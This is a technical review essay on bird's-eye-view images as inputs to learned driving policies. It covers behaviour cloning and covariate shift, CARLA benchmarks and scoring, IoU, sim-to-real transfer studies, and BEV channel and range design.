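# Bird's-eye-view images as the input to learned driving policies: transfer, interpretability and perception errors

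## What a driving policy takes in and how its driving is scored

A driving policy is the function that turns what a car observes into steering and acceleration, or into a short path for a controller to follow. In learned driving, this function is a neural network. Its input might be raw camera images or a bird's-eye view (BEV), a top-down, car-centred picture of the surroundings at a fixed scale, which a separate network produces from the car's sensor data. Researchers who favour the BEV hope that a policy trained on it will transfer more easily to new places, and that people will find it easier to see why the car did what it did. But the policy then depends on the BEV, and if the picture is wrong, the policy acts on incorrect information about the road.

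### Three designs

The conventional design is a pipeline of separate modules. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes a small one. A segmentation network, trained on 2,500 labelled images, sorted the pixels of the camera image into road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object and miscellaneous static things. A rule-based planner switched between five states (follow the road, turn left, turn right, go straight on at a junction, stop for a hazard) and laid out waypoints, which a standard feedback controller tracked. Engineers can inspect and debug each stage of such a system. But the survey *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the stages are optimised for different goals, the detector for average precision and the planner for safety and comfort, and that errors from one stage feed into the next.

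A network that goes from pixels to controls replaces the hand-made stages. The idea dates to 1988, when a system called ALVINN produced steering from a camera and a laser range finder. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a modern version on about 14 hours of human driving, with a single forward-facing camera and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection". The network needs the command because the same view of a junction can call for three different actions. Training tunes the whole network to the driving task, but the network has to learn both to see and to drive from the same demonstrations. It also does not have to produce any intermediate output that a person could check.

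In the third design, the policy reads a mid-level representation, which is a description of the scene between raw sensor data and driving commands, such as a labelled map or a list of objects. The BEV is one of these, and ChauffeurNet, a planner from 2018, already used one. Antonelo, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving*, give the usual reason for separating perception from driving, which is that policy learning can then concentrate on navigation. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), which also trains policies on BEV images in simulation, acknowledges that a deployable car would still need a separate model or a map-based process to build those images. Another drawback, according to Chen and colleagues, is that the policy loses whatever falls outside the categories people chose in advance.

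The label "end-to-end" doesn't reliably indicate a system's design. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), many systems with this label keep intermediate structure, including latent BEV features, which are top-down grids of learned numbers with no fixed human-readable meaning.

### One street scene, drawn twice

Antonelo and colleagues show one moment of a simulated drive both as camera images and as a BEV. The three colour camera images, from the left, centre and right of the car, are each 256 pixels wide and 144 high. The BEV is a stack of square images, 192 pixels on a side. Both sizes come to 36,864 pixels, so the BEV is no coarser than a camera image. A BEV pixel records whether a fixed patch of ground is something such as road, whereas a camera pixel holds a colour, which varies with paint, weather and the time of day.

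In this invented example, the car (E) is approaching a T-junction, where its planned route (\*) turns right. Another vehicle (V) is coming from the left. The rest of the road is marked #, everything else is marked with a dot, and each character covers a square about one lane wide.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
#  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
#  V  #  #  *  *  *  *  *
.  .  .  #  *  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  #  E  .  .  .  .
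.  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  #  #  .  .  .  .
```

From the driver's seat, a crossing road looks like a thin band near the horizon, and a hedge might hide another vehicle. A bird's-eye-view (BEV) image shows a lane at the same width near the car and far from it. *BirdDreams* (2026) pairs recorded front-camera video with schematic BEV video. Each BEV frame covers a square of about 69 metres per side, so one pixel always represents the same distance on the ground.

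Software usually stores the picture as channels, one layer for each kind of thing. In the scene above, the vehicle channel would be blank except at V, and the road channel would be filled at every #, \*, V and E. Antonelo and colleagues use six channels: the planned route, the drivable area, the lane boundaries, and three traffic-light channels from 1, 9 and 16 time steps in the past. They draw all six from the simulator's map of the city, so the result is a ground-truth BEV. A predicted BEV is one that a network, called the BEV generator, estimates from the car's sensors.

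### Learning by imitation and by reward

Most of the policies discussed here learn by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning from recorded observations and expert actions. Given N recorded pairs of an observation s and an action a, training adjusts the policy π to minimise the average loss

(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the policy's action lies from the expert's. The expert may be a human. In simulation it is often a privileged expert, a program or policy that reads the simulator's exact state. Antonelo and colleagues recorded one such program on ten routes and got 21,287 pairs, about 36 minutes of driving.

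The method's weakness appears once the policy drives. If the policy steers slightly too far to the left, the next observation shows the car off the centre of its lane. The expert was seldom there, so the policy has few training examples of that situation and its next action is likely to be worse. This drift of the policy's inputs away from its training data is called covariate shift. A new environment can also cause it.

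Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* how bad the first kind can get. A policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert met would make about Tε errors over T steps if the errors stayed isolated. But after one slip it may face unfamiliar observations for the rest of the drive and err at every remaining step. The first slip can happen at any of the T steps, each with probability ε, and can lead to up to T mistakes, so the worst case is T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps (ten seconds, at ten decisions a second), that means up to ten mistakes instead of 0.1. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner drives, the expert provides the right action for the situations the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with these answers added to the training data. If the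 expert can recover quickly from a slip, mistakes then grow only in proportion to T.

Later theory shows that errors can grow more slowly or faster than this bound, depending on the assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain behaviour cloning can also achieve linear growth if the expert is deterministic, the same policy applies at every step and training uses the logarithmic loss. But steering is continuous, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such guarantees need a precision that continuous actions do not allow. They construct systems in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the systems damp out disturbances. These are theoretical worst cases and were not measured on cars.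 They also prove that compounding stays limited when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's path. This fits a common practice in driving research, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues followed when they injected noise while their human drivers were at the wheel to make the learned policies more robust.

Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The policy tries actions and adjusts to collect more reward, so it learns from the situations its own driving produces. In the experiments of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, speed and progress towards the goal increased the reward, while collision damage and straying onto the sidewalk or the opposite lane reduced it. The policy trained for the equivalent of 12 days and still drove far worse than one that had imitated 14 hours of human driving. Chen and colleagues, in the August 2024 revision of their survey, suspect that reward is too weak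 a signal to train the deep vision networks that driving needs. They also note that reinforcement learning does work when the policy receives privileged simulator information, such as a BEV map, because it then does not have to learn to interpret camera images.

### CARLA and its two towns

Most of this research uses CARLA, the open-source urban driving simulator that Dosovitskiy and colleagues released in 2017. It renders streets, traffic, pedestrians and weather, simulates the car's sensors, and gives researchers the exact position of everything in the scene. It is also popular with reinforcement learning researchers. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 reinforcement learning papers that use CARLA.

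The first release had two towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how often each of their three systems reached its destination in time. The table gives these success rates as percentages, first in the training town and then in the test town, under weather used in training.

| Task | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
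|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 98 → 92 | 95 → 97 | 89 → 74 |
| One turn | 82 → 61 | 89 → 59 | 34 → 12 |
| Navigation | 80 → 24 | 86 → 40 | 14 → 3 |
| Navigation with traffic | 77 → 24 | 83 → 38 | 7 → 2 |

On both navigation tasks, every system's success rate fell by at least half in the new town. New weather in the old town did little harm to the pipeline or the imitator. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the systems having trained in several kinds of weather but only one town, and to the second town's different textures and 3D models.

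Two studies from September 2026, *Diffusion-2BC* and *Closed-Loop Evaluation of Bird's-Eye-View Maps from Cross-View Transformers* (dos Santos, Antonelo and Couto, 2026), still train in Town01 and test in Town02. CARLA's *3rd. Maps and navigation* describes Town01 as a basic layout of T-junctions and Town02 as similar but smaller. The towns therefore differ mostly in appearance, which a ground-truth BEV removes, leaving the policy with similar road layouts in both. A good Town02 result is weak evidence that a policy using this input can handle roundabouts or motorways.

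### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recording and compares the policy's output with what the recorded driver did, so the policy's actions don't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions determine what it observes next, so even a small drift to the left changes its later observations. Open-loop tests take few resources to run, are repeatable and can use real sensor data, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery. They can also penalise good driving. Chen and colleagues give the example of a merge into a turning lane, where going now and going a little later may both be fine, but the policy scores worse if its choice differs from the recorded driver's.

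Open-loop and closed-loop tests often disagree. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction error can differ dramatically in how they drive. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven planners. The planner with the smallest open-loop trajectory error had the second-worst closed-loop score. Across all seven, the rank correlation between error and closed-loop score was −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with better driving. With only seven planners, −0.36 cannot be distinguished from no relation. A newer open-loop score, which checks for collisions, leaving the drivable area and lack of progress, predicted closed-loop results much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight planners.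 Closed-loop results remain the stronger evidence that a policy drives well, though they nearly always come from a simulator.

### The driving score

CARLA's main closed-loop metric is the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The penalty starts at 1, and under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* each infraction multiplies it by a fixed factor: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. A car that completes 80% of its route and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.7 = 56. A second red light lowers the penalty to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the score to about 39. A car that commits no infractions but gets stuck 56% of the way along its route also scores 56, so the score is of little use for judging a policy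 without the route completion and infractions behind it.

CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because participants had worked out that stopping early could score higher than finishing the route when penalties were multiplied. Under the old formula, a car that runs one red light in every quarter of the route has 75 × 0.343, or 25.7 points, after three quarters and 24.0 at the end. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the infraction coefficients), with 0.40 for a red light. The same car now has 34.1 points after three quarters and 38.5 at the end. The drive that scored 56 scores about 57 under the new formula, but the difference grows with more infractions, and CARLA advises against comparing results from before and after the change. Antonelo and colleagues use the older, multiplicative formula.

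### Intersection over union

The driving score measures the car's behaviour. Researchers measure the accuracy of a predicted BEV separately, using intersection over union (IoU). For each channel, IoU is the area shared by the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the area covered by either or both. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

In the T-junction scene, the true route covers six squares. Suppose a BEV generator carries the route one square too far ahead before it turns, so that it runs along the upper row of the crossing road, which is the oncoming lane where traffic keeps to the right. The predicted route covers seven squares, and only two of them, the one directly in front of the car and the one after it, belong to the true route. The union is 6 + 7 − 2 = 11 squares, so the IoU is 2/11, or 0.18. Pixel accuracy is much higher despite the error, since 72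 of the 81 squares, or 89%, are correct, most of them because they are empty in both pictures.

Thin or small things lose overlap quickly when they are slightly misplaced, and measured values vary widely between channels. One of the generators that dos Santos and colleagues tested in Town02 reached an overlap of 0.82 for road surface, 0.58 for the planned route, 0.31 for lane boundaries, 0.23 for vehicles and almost zero for pedestrians.

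## Deciding whether an intermediate image will help a policy transfer

In CARLA's first benchmark, the move to a new town cost the imitation policy more than half of its navigation successes. Supporters of intermediate images argue that much of such a loss comes from things that don't matter for driving, such as the colour of the asphalt or the angle of the sun. If the policy never receives them, it cannot learn to depend on them. For this to work, four things have to be true:

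- The image leaves out these nuisance factors.
- It keeps everything the driving task needs.
- A network can produce the same kind of image in the new setting.
- The policy does not depend on the particular errors of the network that produced its training images.

In *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors*, Sax, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe the trade-off between discarding and keeping information as a condition on φ, the network that converts a camera image into something simpler. If P is the distribution of camera images in training and Q is the distribution in the test setting, a good φ makes φ(P) ≈ φ(Q) without lowering the reward that a policy can reach in training. Converting every image to solid black would make φ(P) and φ(Q) identical, but it would lower the reward because the policy could not see the road.

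The best-known tests of the argument date from 2018 to 2020, and none used BEV images. The driving studies kept the camera's perspective, and the robot studies mostly gave the policy a vision network's internal features instead of an image. The tests are also dated, because they mainly compare against networks that learned vision from scratch, and developers can now start from vision models already trained on huge image collections.

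### Where a gain can come from

An image that a network computes from the camera image cannot hold more information about the scene than the camera image does. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. For a scene S and a camera image X,

I(S; φ(X)) ≤ I(S; X),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If a hedge hides a car from the camera, the network can at best guess that the car is there. A ground-truth image is different, because it can include the hidden car. A policy that drives well on ground-truth images may therefore owe part of its success to information that no camera could supply.

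A predicted image can improve driving in two ways. First, the network that produces it has usually learned from extra labels, such as road outlines drawn by people, which teach it what roads look like in general. Driving demonstrations teach this only indirectly. Second, the image may present the available information in a form that a policy can learn from more easily.

Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019), in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, measured the effect of pixel labels and other intermediate images on driving, using the video game Grand Theft Auto V as a simulator. Their agents learned to steer by imitating 3.5 hours of the game's autopilot driving on 100 routes, while a separate controller held the speed at 25 miles per hour. The agents were then tested on 40 routes in parts of the map where they had never driven. Some agents received only the camera image. Others also received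 up to four kinds of intermediate image: labels for each pixel, depth, motion between frames, and surface colour without lighting.

Agents given all the true intermediate images succeeded roughly twice as often in new areas as image-only agents, both with the car and with a dirt bike on mountain trails. They still did significantly better when a small network predicted the intermediate images from the camera. Labels and depth helped most, while motion and surface colour helped less.

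As a control, Zhou and colleagues built an agent with the same networks as the one that predicted its intermediate images, but trained all of it on steering alone, without vision labels. On training routes, the agents were nearly tied. In the city, the success rates were 97% without labels, 100% with predicted images and 97% with true ones, and on the trails they were 100%, 94% and 98%. The large differences appeared only in new areas, where the agent without labels needed about ten times as much driving data to match the one with predicted images. Network size can't explain this, since the two had the same architecture. Vision labels replaced a lot of driving data in this experiment, so an intermediate image is most worth using where labels are easy to get and demonstrations are hard to collect. However, the agents also received the camera image, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy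 loses when it gets only the intermediate image.

A robot-arm experiment provides evidence that the form of a policy's input matters. In *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*, Chen, Sax and colleagues (2020) trained one policy to pick up and place ten differently shaped objects using the simulator's exact state, including the coordinates of each object's surface. It succeeded 2% of the time, even on the training objects. Another policy, which used features from a network trained to estimate surface normals (the direction each visible surface faces), succeeded 96% of the time on the training objects and 90% on new ones. The exact state held more information, but the policy could not learn from it in that form.

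### Changing the town and the weather

*Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) tests the argument on driving. In its system, a segmentation network marks each pixel of the camera image as road or not road. The policy takes this two-colour image and a command (left, straight or right), and outputs the directions of two points to drive through, 5 and 20 metres ahead. A standard feedback controller then steers towards the nearer point.

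The policy learned from 28 hours of driving by a privileged expert in CARLA's Town01, in clear weather and without other traffic. Its input was road masks from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a public dataset of labelled photographs of real streets. Müller and colleagues used these masks instead of the perfect ones the simulator could have supplied, so that the policy could adapt to the network's mistakes.

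They then ran 25 trials in each combination of two towns and two kinds of weather. The new weather was a cloudy day after rain. A network that went directly from camera image to steering and throttle drove fairly well in the training conditions, but its success rate fell to a quarter in the new town, Town02, and it completed no trials in the new weather. The road-mask system did better than every image-based policy in the training conditions, in the new town and in the new weather. Data augmentation, in the form of random changes to the colours and brightness of the camera images during training, doubled the road-mask system's success rate in the hardest case, where both the town and the weather were new.

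Part of the gain in Müller and colleagues' results came from predicting waypoints instead of controls. An image policy that predicted waypoints succeeded about twice as often in Town02 as one that predicted controls. A policy that went from road mask to controls performed weakly overall. Only the policy that went from road mask to waypoints worked well, so the results do not isolate the benefit of the intermediate image.

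The image policies failed completely in new weather partly because their training data had only one kind of weather, unlike the data for CARLA's first benchmark. Müller and colleagues checked this with domain randomisation, which means varying the appearance of the training scenes. An image policy trained in 12 kinds of weather, none of them the test weather, coped with the test weather to some extent, though less well than the road-mask system.

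Varied training data is a better substitute for an intermediate image when the variation closely matches the new setting. *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (Sax, Emi and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in a simulator based on the video game Doom. At first, only agents with pretrained vision features could handle new wall textures, but this advantage disappeared when the training textures resembled the test textures.

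Chen, Sax and colleagues made training and test match less closely by training with random colours that never appeared in the test. The table gives percentage success rates, first in training and then with the new colours, for an arm that either reaches for a target or picks up a cube and places it.

| Policy input | Random colours in training | Reach | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | 100 → 4 | 0 → 0 |
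| Segmentation features | No | 100 → 88 | 100 → 92 |
| Surface-normal features | No | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Raw pixels | Yes | 70 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Segmentation features | Yes | 100 → 100 | 98 → 98 |
| Surface-normal features | Yes | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Randomisation helped the pixel policy a little with new colours but made the reaching task harder to learn. The comparison somewhat favours the vision features, because Chen, Sax and colleagues had fine-tuned the networks that produce them on images from the simulator, but they also chose the training settings to suit the pixel policy.

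### From simulation to the real world

Müller and colleagues tested their policy on a one-fifth-scale truck without further training. The truck had to follow a road for 10 to 50 metres from 11 starting points, in two places and in varied weather. The road-mask system succeeded in 82% of trials without augmentation and 100% with it. The best image policy succeeded in 27%, and they suspect that even this was partly due to luck and to sunny weather like the simulator's.

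These figures correspond to 9, 11 and 3 successes out of 11 trials. The difference between 3 and 9 is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03), but the difference between 9 and 11 could easily be. Even 11 successes in 11 trials is compatible with a true success rate of about 72%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

They then drove the augmented system along three longer routes, with a person sending the turn commands. None of the other systems took part.

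| Route | Missed turns | Severe infractions | Mild infractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 km | 1 of 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.7 km | 1 of 8 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.1 km | 2 of 8 | 1 | 5 |

Whenever the truck missed a turn, it succeeded on the second attempt. In the one severe case, it drove two wheels onto a kerb and got stuck. This was an impressive result in 2018 for a policy trained only in a simulator.

But the segmentation network had trained on thousands of labelled photographs of real streets, while the image policies had trained only on images from CARLA. The trials therefore don't show that road masks transfer better than other ways of using the same photographs. Being able to use such photographs is still a practical advantage of the design, since a developer can collect them without driving a car.

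The images used to train the segmentation network strongly affected how well it transferred. Müller and colleagues tested segmentation networks on 36 labelled images from a real urban area. A network trained only in simulation reached an IoU of 0.975 on simulated images but 0.567 on the real ones, while the Cityscapes network reached 0.922 and 0.874. If they had trained the whole system in the simulator, the road mask would have failed to transfer. They also had to vary the camera's height, tilt and field of view in training, because the policy otherwise overfitted to one camera. A road mask in camera perspective still changes when the camera moves. A BEV can remove this dependence, but only if the generator accounts for the camera's position correctly.

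In a larger real-world test, Chen, Sax and colleagues took policies trained to navigate in one simulated building and ran them on a wheeled robot in two real buildings, for a total of 594 runs. They measured success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives full credit only for reaching the goal by the shortest route. With the best vision features, the robot scored 0.608 and reached the goal in about 70% of runs. The policy trained from scratch on pixels scored 0.319 and reached the goal in about 40% of runs, no better than a policy that received no image and relied on the target's direction and odometry.

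Sax, Zhang and colleagues had found a similar gap within simulation. They trained one policy with vision features and another from scratch in four buildings. Both earned the same reward in those buildings, but in new ones the policy with vision features scored 0.65 and the from-scratch policy scored 0.46. Policies with vision features trained in eight buildings did at least as well as the from-scratch policy trained in all 72. These results support the claim about nuisance factors more firmly than the truck trials do, though the robots moved through static rooms without traffic.

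### What the image has to keep

The road mask worked because the truck only had to follow empty roads, and a person told it when to turn. Müller and colleagues point out that the mask leaves out lane markings, traffic signs, the state of traffic lights and other road users. A policy that relies on such a mask could transfer well between towns and still run red lights.

It is hard to predict which information will matter, even for tasks that look alike. Sax, Zhang and colleagues compared features from networks trained for 24 vision tasks by using them in three indoor navigation tasks. Features from object classification worked best for finding a wooden crate, and features from distance estimation worked best for exploring a building, presumably because an explorer has to find open space. Neither did particularly well on the other task. Across the three tasks, the features' rank correlations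 were −0.09, 0.07 and 0.15, so a feature's result on one task was almost no help in predicting its result on another. A set of four features chosen to cover many needs did almost as well as the best single feature for each task.

For a given task, however, the ranking was fairly stable between simulation and the real robot. Chen, Sax and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.77. A developer can therefore compare candidate images in a simulator before building anything for a real vehicle, provided the simulated task includes everything the real one requires.

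*GaussGym* (2025), a framework for training robots in reconstructed scenes, gives a simple example of an input that omits essential information. A robot had to cross a cluttered area where stepping on a yellow floor patch incurred a penalty. The policy with colour images avoided the patch, but the policy with only depth images walked through it, because a flat yellow patch has the same depth as the floor around it. The penalty depended on colour, which is a nuisance factor for many other purposes. A BEV without a traffic-light channel likewise omits information that a driving policy needs at a junction.

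### Errors particular to one generator

Müller and colleagues trained their policy on the output of the segmentation network that later ran on the truck. This was sensible, since the policy could learn to tolerate that network's typical mistakes, but it means their results can't show whether the policy would tolerate another network's mistakes. They suggest adapting the system to a new country or new weather by tuning only the perception module. However, the tuned module may make errors the policy hasn't learned to handle.

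Chen, Sax and colleagues took vision networks from different stages of training and trained policies on the features of each. Where a feature suited the task at all, a more accurate network generally produced a better policy. But each policy had trained with its own version of the network, so these experiments also don't show what happens when someone replaces the network under a finished policy. The substitution test measures this directly by keeping the policy fixed and swapping its ground-truth BEV for a predicted one.

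Errors in BEV images may be large. The generator that dos Santos and colleagues tested in Town02 would give a policy that had relied on a perfect pedestrian channel one that was nearly always blank.

### Pretrained vision models as the alternative

A policy that takes camera images as input can now start from a vision model that already produces similar features for a car in sunshine and a car in rain. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) measures how much this helps. Mallak and Maalouf trained policies on countryside drives on dry summer days, then tested them with changes to the season, weather, time of day, surroundings and other road users. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds camera views from recordings of real drives.

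Policies that used fixed features from the vision models DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 had average success rates of 84.0%, 86.4% and 88.5% in tests under changed conditions. Policies without pretrained features succeeded in 57.2% of tests with a vision transformer (a current type of image network) and 40.4% with an older convolutional network. With three changes at once, the policies with pretrained features stayed above 85%, while all the others fell below 50%. Each test lasted only 200 simulator steps, less than seven seconds of driving, so the results are weak evidence about errors that build up over a long route. BLIP-2 took more than two seconds per decision, which is far too slow for a car, while DINO took about 40 milliseconds.

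Mallak and Maalouf did not include a segmentation or BEV policy, so their results cannot rank the two approaches. The results do make the older comparisons look less relevant, because removing texture and lighting no longer requires a hand-designed intermediate image. The image policy that succeeded in 27% of the truck trials did not use a pretrained vision model, and one built on a modern pretrained model would probably have done better.

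The extra labels do not require an intermediate image either. *DriveZero* (2026), a system that transfers driving skills from a simulator-trained policy to a camera policy, has no hand-labelled auxiliary vision tasks. Its image network learns to reproduce the features of several existing models, including one that provides object boundaries much as segmentation labels would and another that estimates depth. Much of the knowledge in those models came from other people's data, so the developers get part of the benefit of labels without making any themselves.

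Pretrained features also have limits. Mallak and Maalouf's BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 60.6% of tests when the only change was from countryside to city, its worst result with a single change. City streets look different and also have more clutter and more hidden objects. A BEV would remove some of the visual clutter, but a policy trained on country roads would still meet unfamiliar layouts and traffic.

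The newest test, *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026), combines both ideas. Yin and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation on simplified camera views that show roads, lanes, road users and traffic lights in flat colours. These intermediate images are in camera perspective, not BEV. The policy learned mostly by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy control all the road users. The researchers then froze the part of the network that makes driving decisions and replaced the image encoder with a new one based on the pretrained model DINOv3. They trained this encoder to produce the same internal features from a realistic camera view as the old encoder had produced from the flat-coloured version. The finished policy uses camera images directly, without generating the simplified view.

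To test whether the simplified images mattered, they trained a second policy on a vectorised state, which is a list of the exact positions and speeds of surrounding objects, and moved it to camera images using the same data and training method. In simulation, the two policies drove about equally well, scoring 88.8 and 90.9 on one benchmark and 71.8 and 71.9 on another. After the move to camera images, the policy trained on simplified images kept 95% and 97% of its scores, while the policy trained on the vectorised state kept 66% and 75%.

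Yin and colleagues attribute the gap to the policy trained on the vectorised state having learned to use information that the camera could not provide, namely vehicles hidden behind others and their exact speeds. The two inputs also differ in format, which may account for part of the gap. If this explanation is right, it also applies to many ground-truth BEV images, which show hidden vehicles too. A designer could remove these vehicles from the training images, but the images would then show less of the scene.

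This is the strongest recent evidence that learning from simplified images helps a policy transfer. The second stage needed only 25 hours of camera views. With 2.2 hours, the policy scored 80.1 on the first benchmark, while the best competing camera planner scored 78.4 after learning from 1,800 hours of driving. The policy learned to drive from five million simulated hours. All the camera views in training and testing were reconstructed from recorded scenes, and the policy never drove a real car.

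### A bird's-eye view in a full-size van

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) directly tests transfer with BEV images on a real road vehicle. Its generator labels the pixels of a single front-camera image with an existing segmentation network, then projects the labels onto the ground to make a BEV image covering 20 by 20 metres. The same two steps are used in CARLA and on the vehicle, so the policy receives the same kind of image in both. The policy trained first on ground-truth BEV images and then on generated ones. It outputs a desired speed and path curvature instead of pedal and steering commands, because a van and a simulated car respond differently to the same commands.

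The policy had no training on real driving, but it drove a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin, where it followed another car, avoided obstacles and dealt with stop signs. The route came from a recorded GPS track, a safety driver could take over, and a safety layer limited the speed to 15 km/h during initial tests. Huang and colleagues call this a proof of concept.

They also offer a formal guarantee. If J is the total reward the policy can expect, with later rewards counting for less, then

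J(real) ≥ J(simulated) − C₁ε₁ − C₂ε₂ − C₃δ/(1 − γ)².

Here ε₁ is the segmentation error, ε₂ is the error of the low-level controller, and the C's are constants. The distance δ between the BEV images in late training and those on the road runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), and γ is the discount factor applied to rewards at each time step. The inequality is useful for separating the sources of loss, but it guarantees very little. In the experiments γ was 0.98, so 1/(1 − γ)² is 2,500. With the constant that Huang and colleagues give for this term, the permitted loss exceeds the full range of J once δ passes 0.02, and camera noise and unfamiliar streets could easily push δ higher than that.

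Huang and colleagues applied the method to three policies with different reward designs and tested each on ten routes in Town02 of the CARLA simulator, where the policies had also trained. With generated BEV images and the new controls, success rates fell to between 20% and 27%, and the cars covered 44% to 69% of their original distance. The new controls alone had already shortened the drives, so the BEV generator accounts for only part of the decline.

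## Choosing what the bird's-eye view shows

The designer decides how large an area the BEV image covers and what it contains. The image that guided the van in Madison covered only 20 by 20 metres. This is enough for slow driving, but a car on a main road has to react to things much further away.

### What a top-down grid gains and loses

A front-view segmentation, such as the road mask that Müller and colleagues used, keeps the camera's perspective, so an object's width in pixels is fW/Z, where W is its real width, Z is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the image is 256 pixels wide and the field of view is 90 degrees, f is 128, and a car 1.8 metres wide covers 23 pixels at 10 metres but only 5 at 50 metres. In a BEV image with a scale of 0.2 metres per pixel, the car covers 9 pixels at either distance.

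A policy that reads the BEV image therefore needs to learn only one size of car and can read distances directly from the grid. This suits convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in an image. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, give this as one reason for using a top-down input, and add that people can also read such an input.

The view from above loses height, so a branch hanging over the road could look the same as one lying on it. A pedestrian becomes a small rectangle that doesn't show a raised hand or a glance towards the car. The image also omits brake lights, unless the designer adds them, and any object outside the chosen categories. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) describes a planner that reads a list of objects and a coarse BEV map, neither of which includes fences. When oncoming cars cut into its lane on certain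 rural roads, the planner repeatedly hits the roadside fence. The privileged expert it imitated took the fences into account, so the planner learned from manoeuvres whose cause was missing from its input.

### Channels

*End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical set of channels for CARLA. Its policy, Roach, was trained by reinforcement learning and then served as a privileged expert for camera policies. Roach's input image shows the drivable area, the intended route and the lane lines, with solid lines in white and broken ones in grey. Other channels show boxes for vehicles and cyclists, boxes for pedestrians, and the places where the car may have to stop. Red lights and stop signs have the brightest shade, yellow lights a middle one and green lights a darker one. The car's speed, gear and current controls enter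 the network separately, as numbers.

Some of these channels give the policy information it would otherwise have to work out or remember. Roach's image colours the stop line according to the traffic light, so the policy doesn't have to find the light and decide whether it applies. A stop sign appears in the image when the car comes near and disappears once the car has fully stopped. This allowed Zhang and colleagues to use a smaller network without memory. On a real car, other software would have to track whether the car had stopped, and the policy would depend on that software being right.

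*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) builds on Roach and adds channels for speed signs, static objects and shoulder lanes. It also draws open doors, brake lights, indicators and emergency lights as special boxes in the vehicle channel. Designers can therefore restore some of the information that the top-down view loses, at least in a simulator that provides the state of every lamp.

Outside the simulator, the quality of the BEV generator limits which channels a policy can use. Dos Santos and colleagues trained generators to predict six channels but gave their policy only the road, route and lane boundaries, partly because the generators predicted vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights so poorly. They then tested the policy on roads without other traffic and with the traffic lights switched off.

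### Range, scale and the position of the car

The distance that the image shows ahead of the car sets a limit on safe speed. Suppose the car needs one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². From a speed of v metres per second, it stops within

v + v²/12

metres, where the first term is the distance covered in the reaction time and the second is the braking distance. If the image shows d metres ahead, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

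v = √(36 + 12d) − 6.

Antonelo and colleagues place the car at the centre of the BEV image. With this placement, an image 192 pixels on a side shows 96 pixels ahead of the car. At an illustrative 0.2 metres per pixel, that is 19.2 metres, and the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is √266.4 − 6 = 10.3 m/s, or about 37 km/h. At one metre per pixel, the image shows 96 metres ahead, and the car can stop from about 102 km/h. The table gives the formula's results for these two cases and three published designs.

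| Design | Pixels per side | Metres per pixel | View ahead | Can stop from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, car at centre | 192 | 0.2 | 19.2 m | 37 km/h |
| Zhang and colleagues | 192 | 0.2 | 30 m | 50 km/h |
| Bansal and colleagues | 400 | 0.2 | 64 m | 80 km/h |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 256 | 0.5 | 78 m | 91 km/h |
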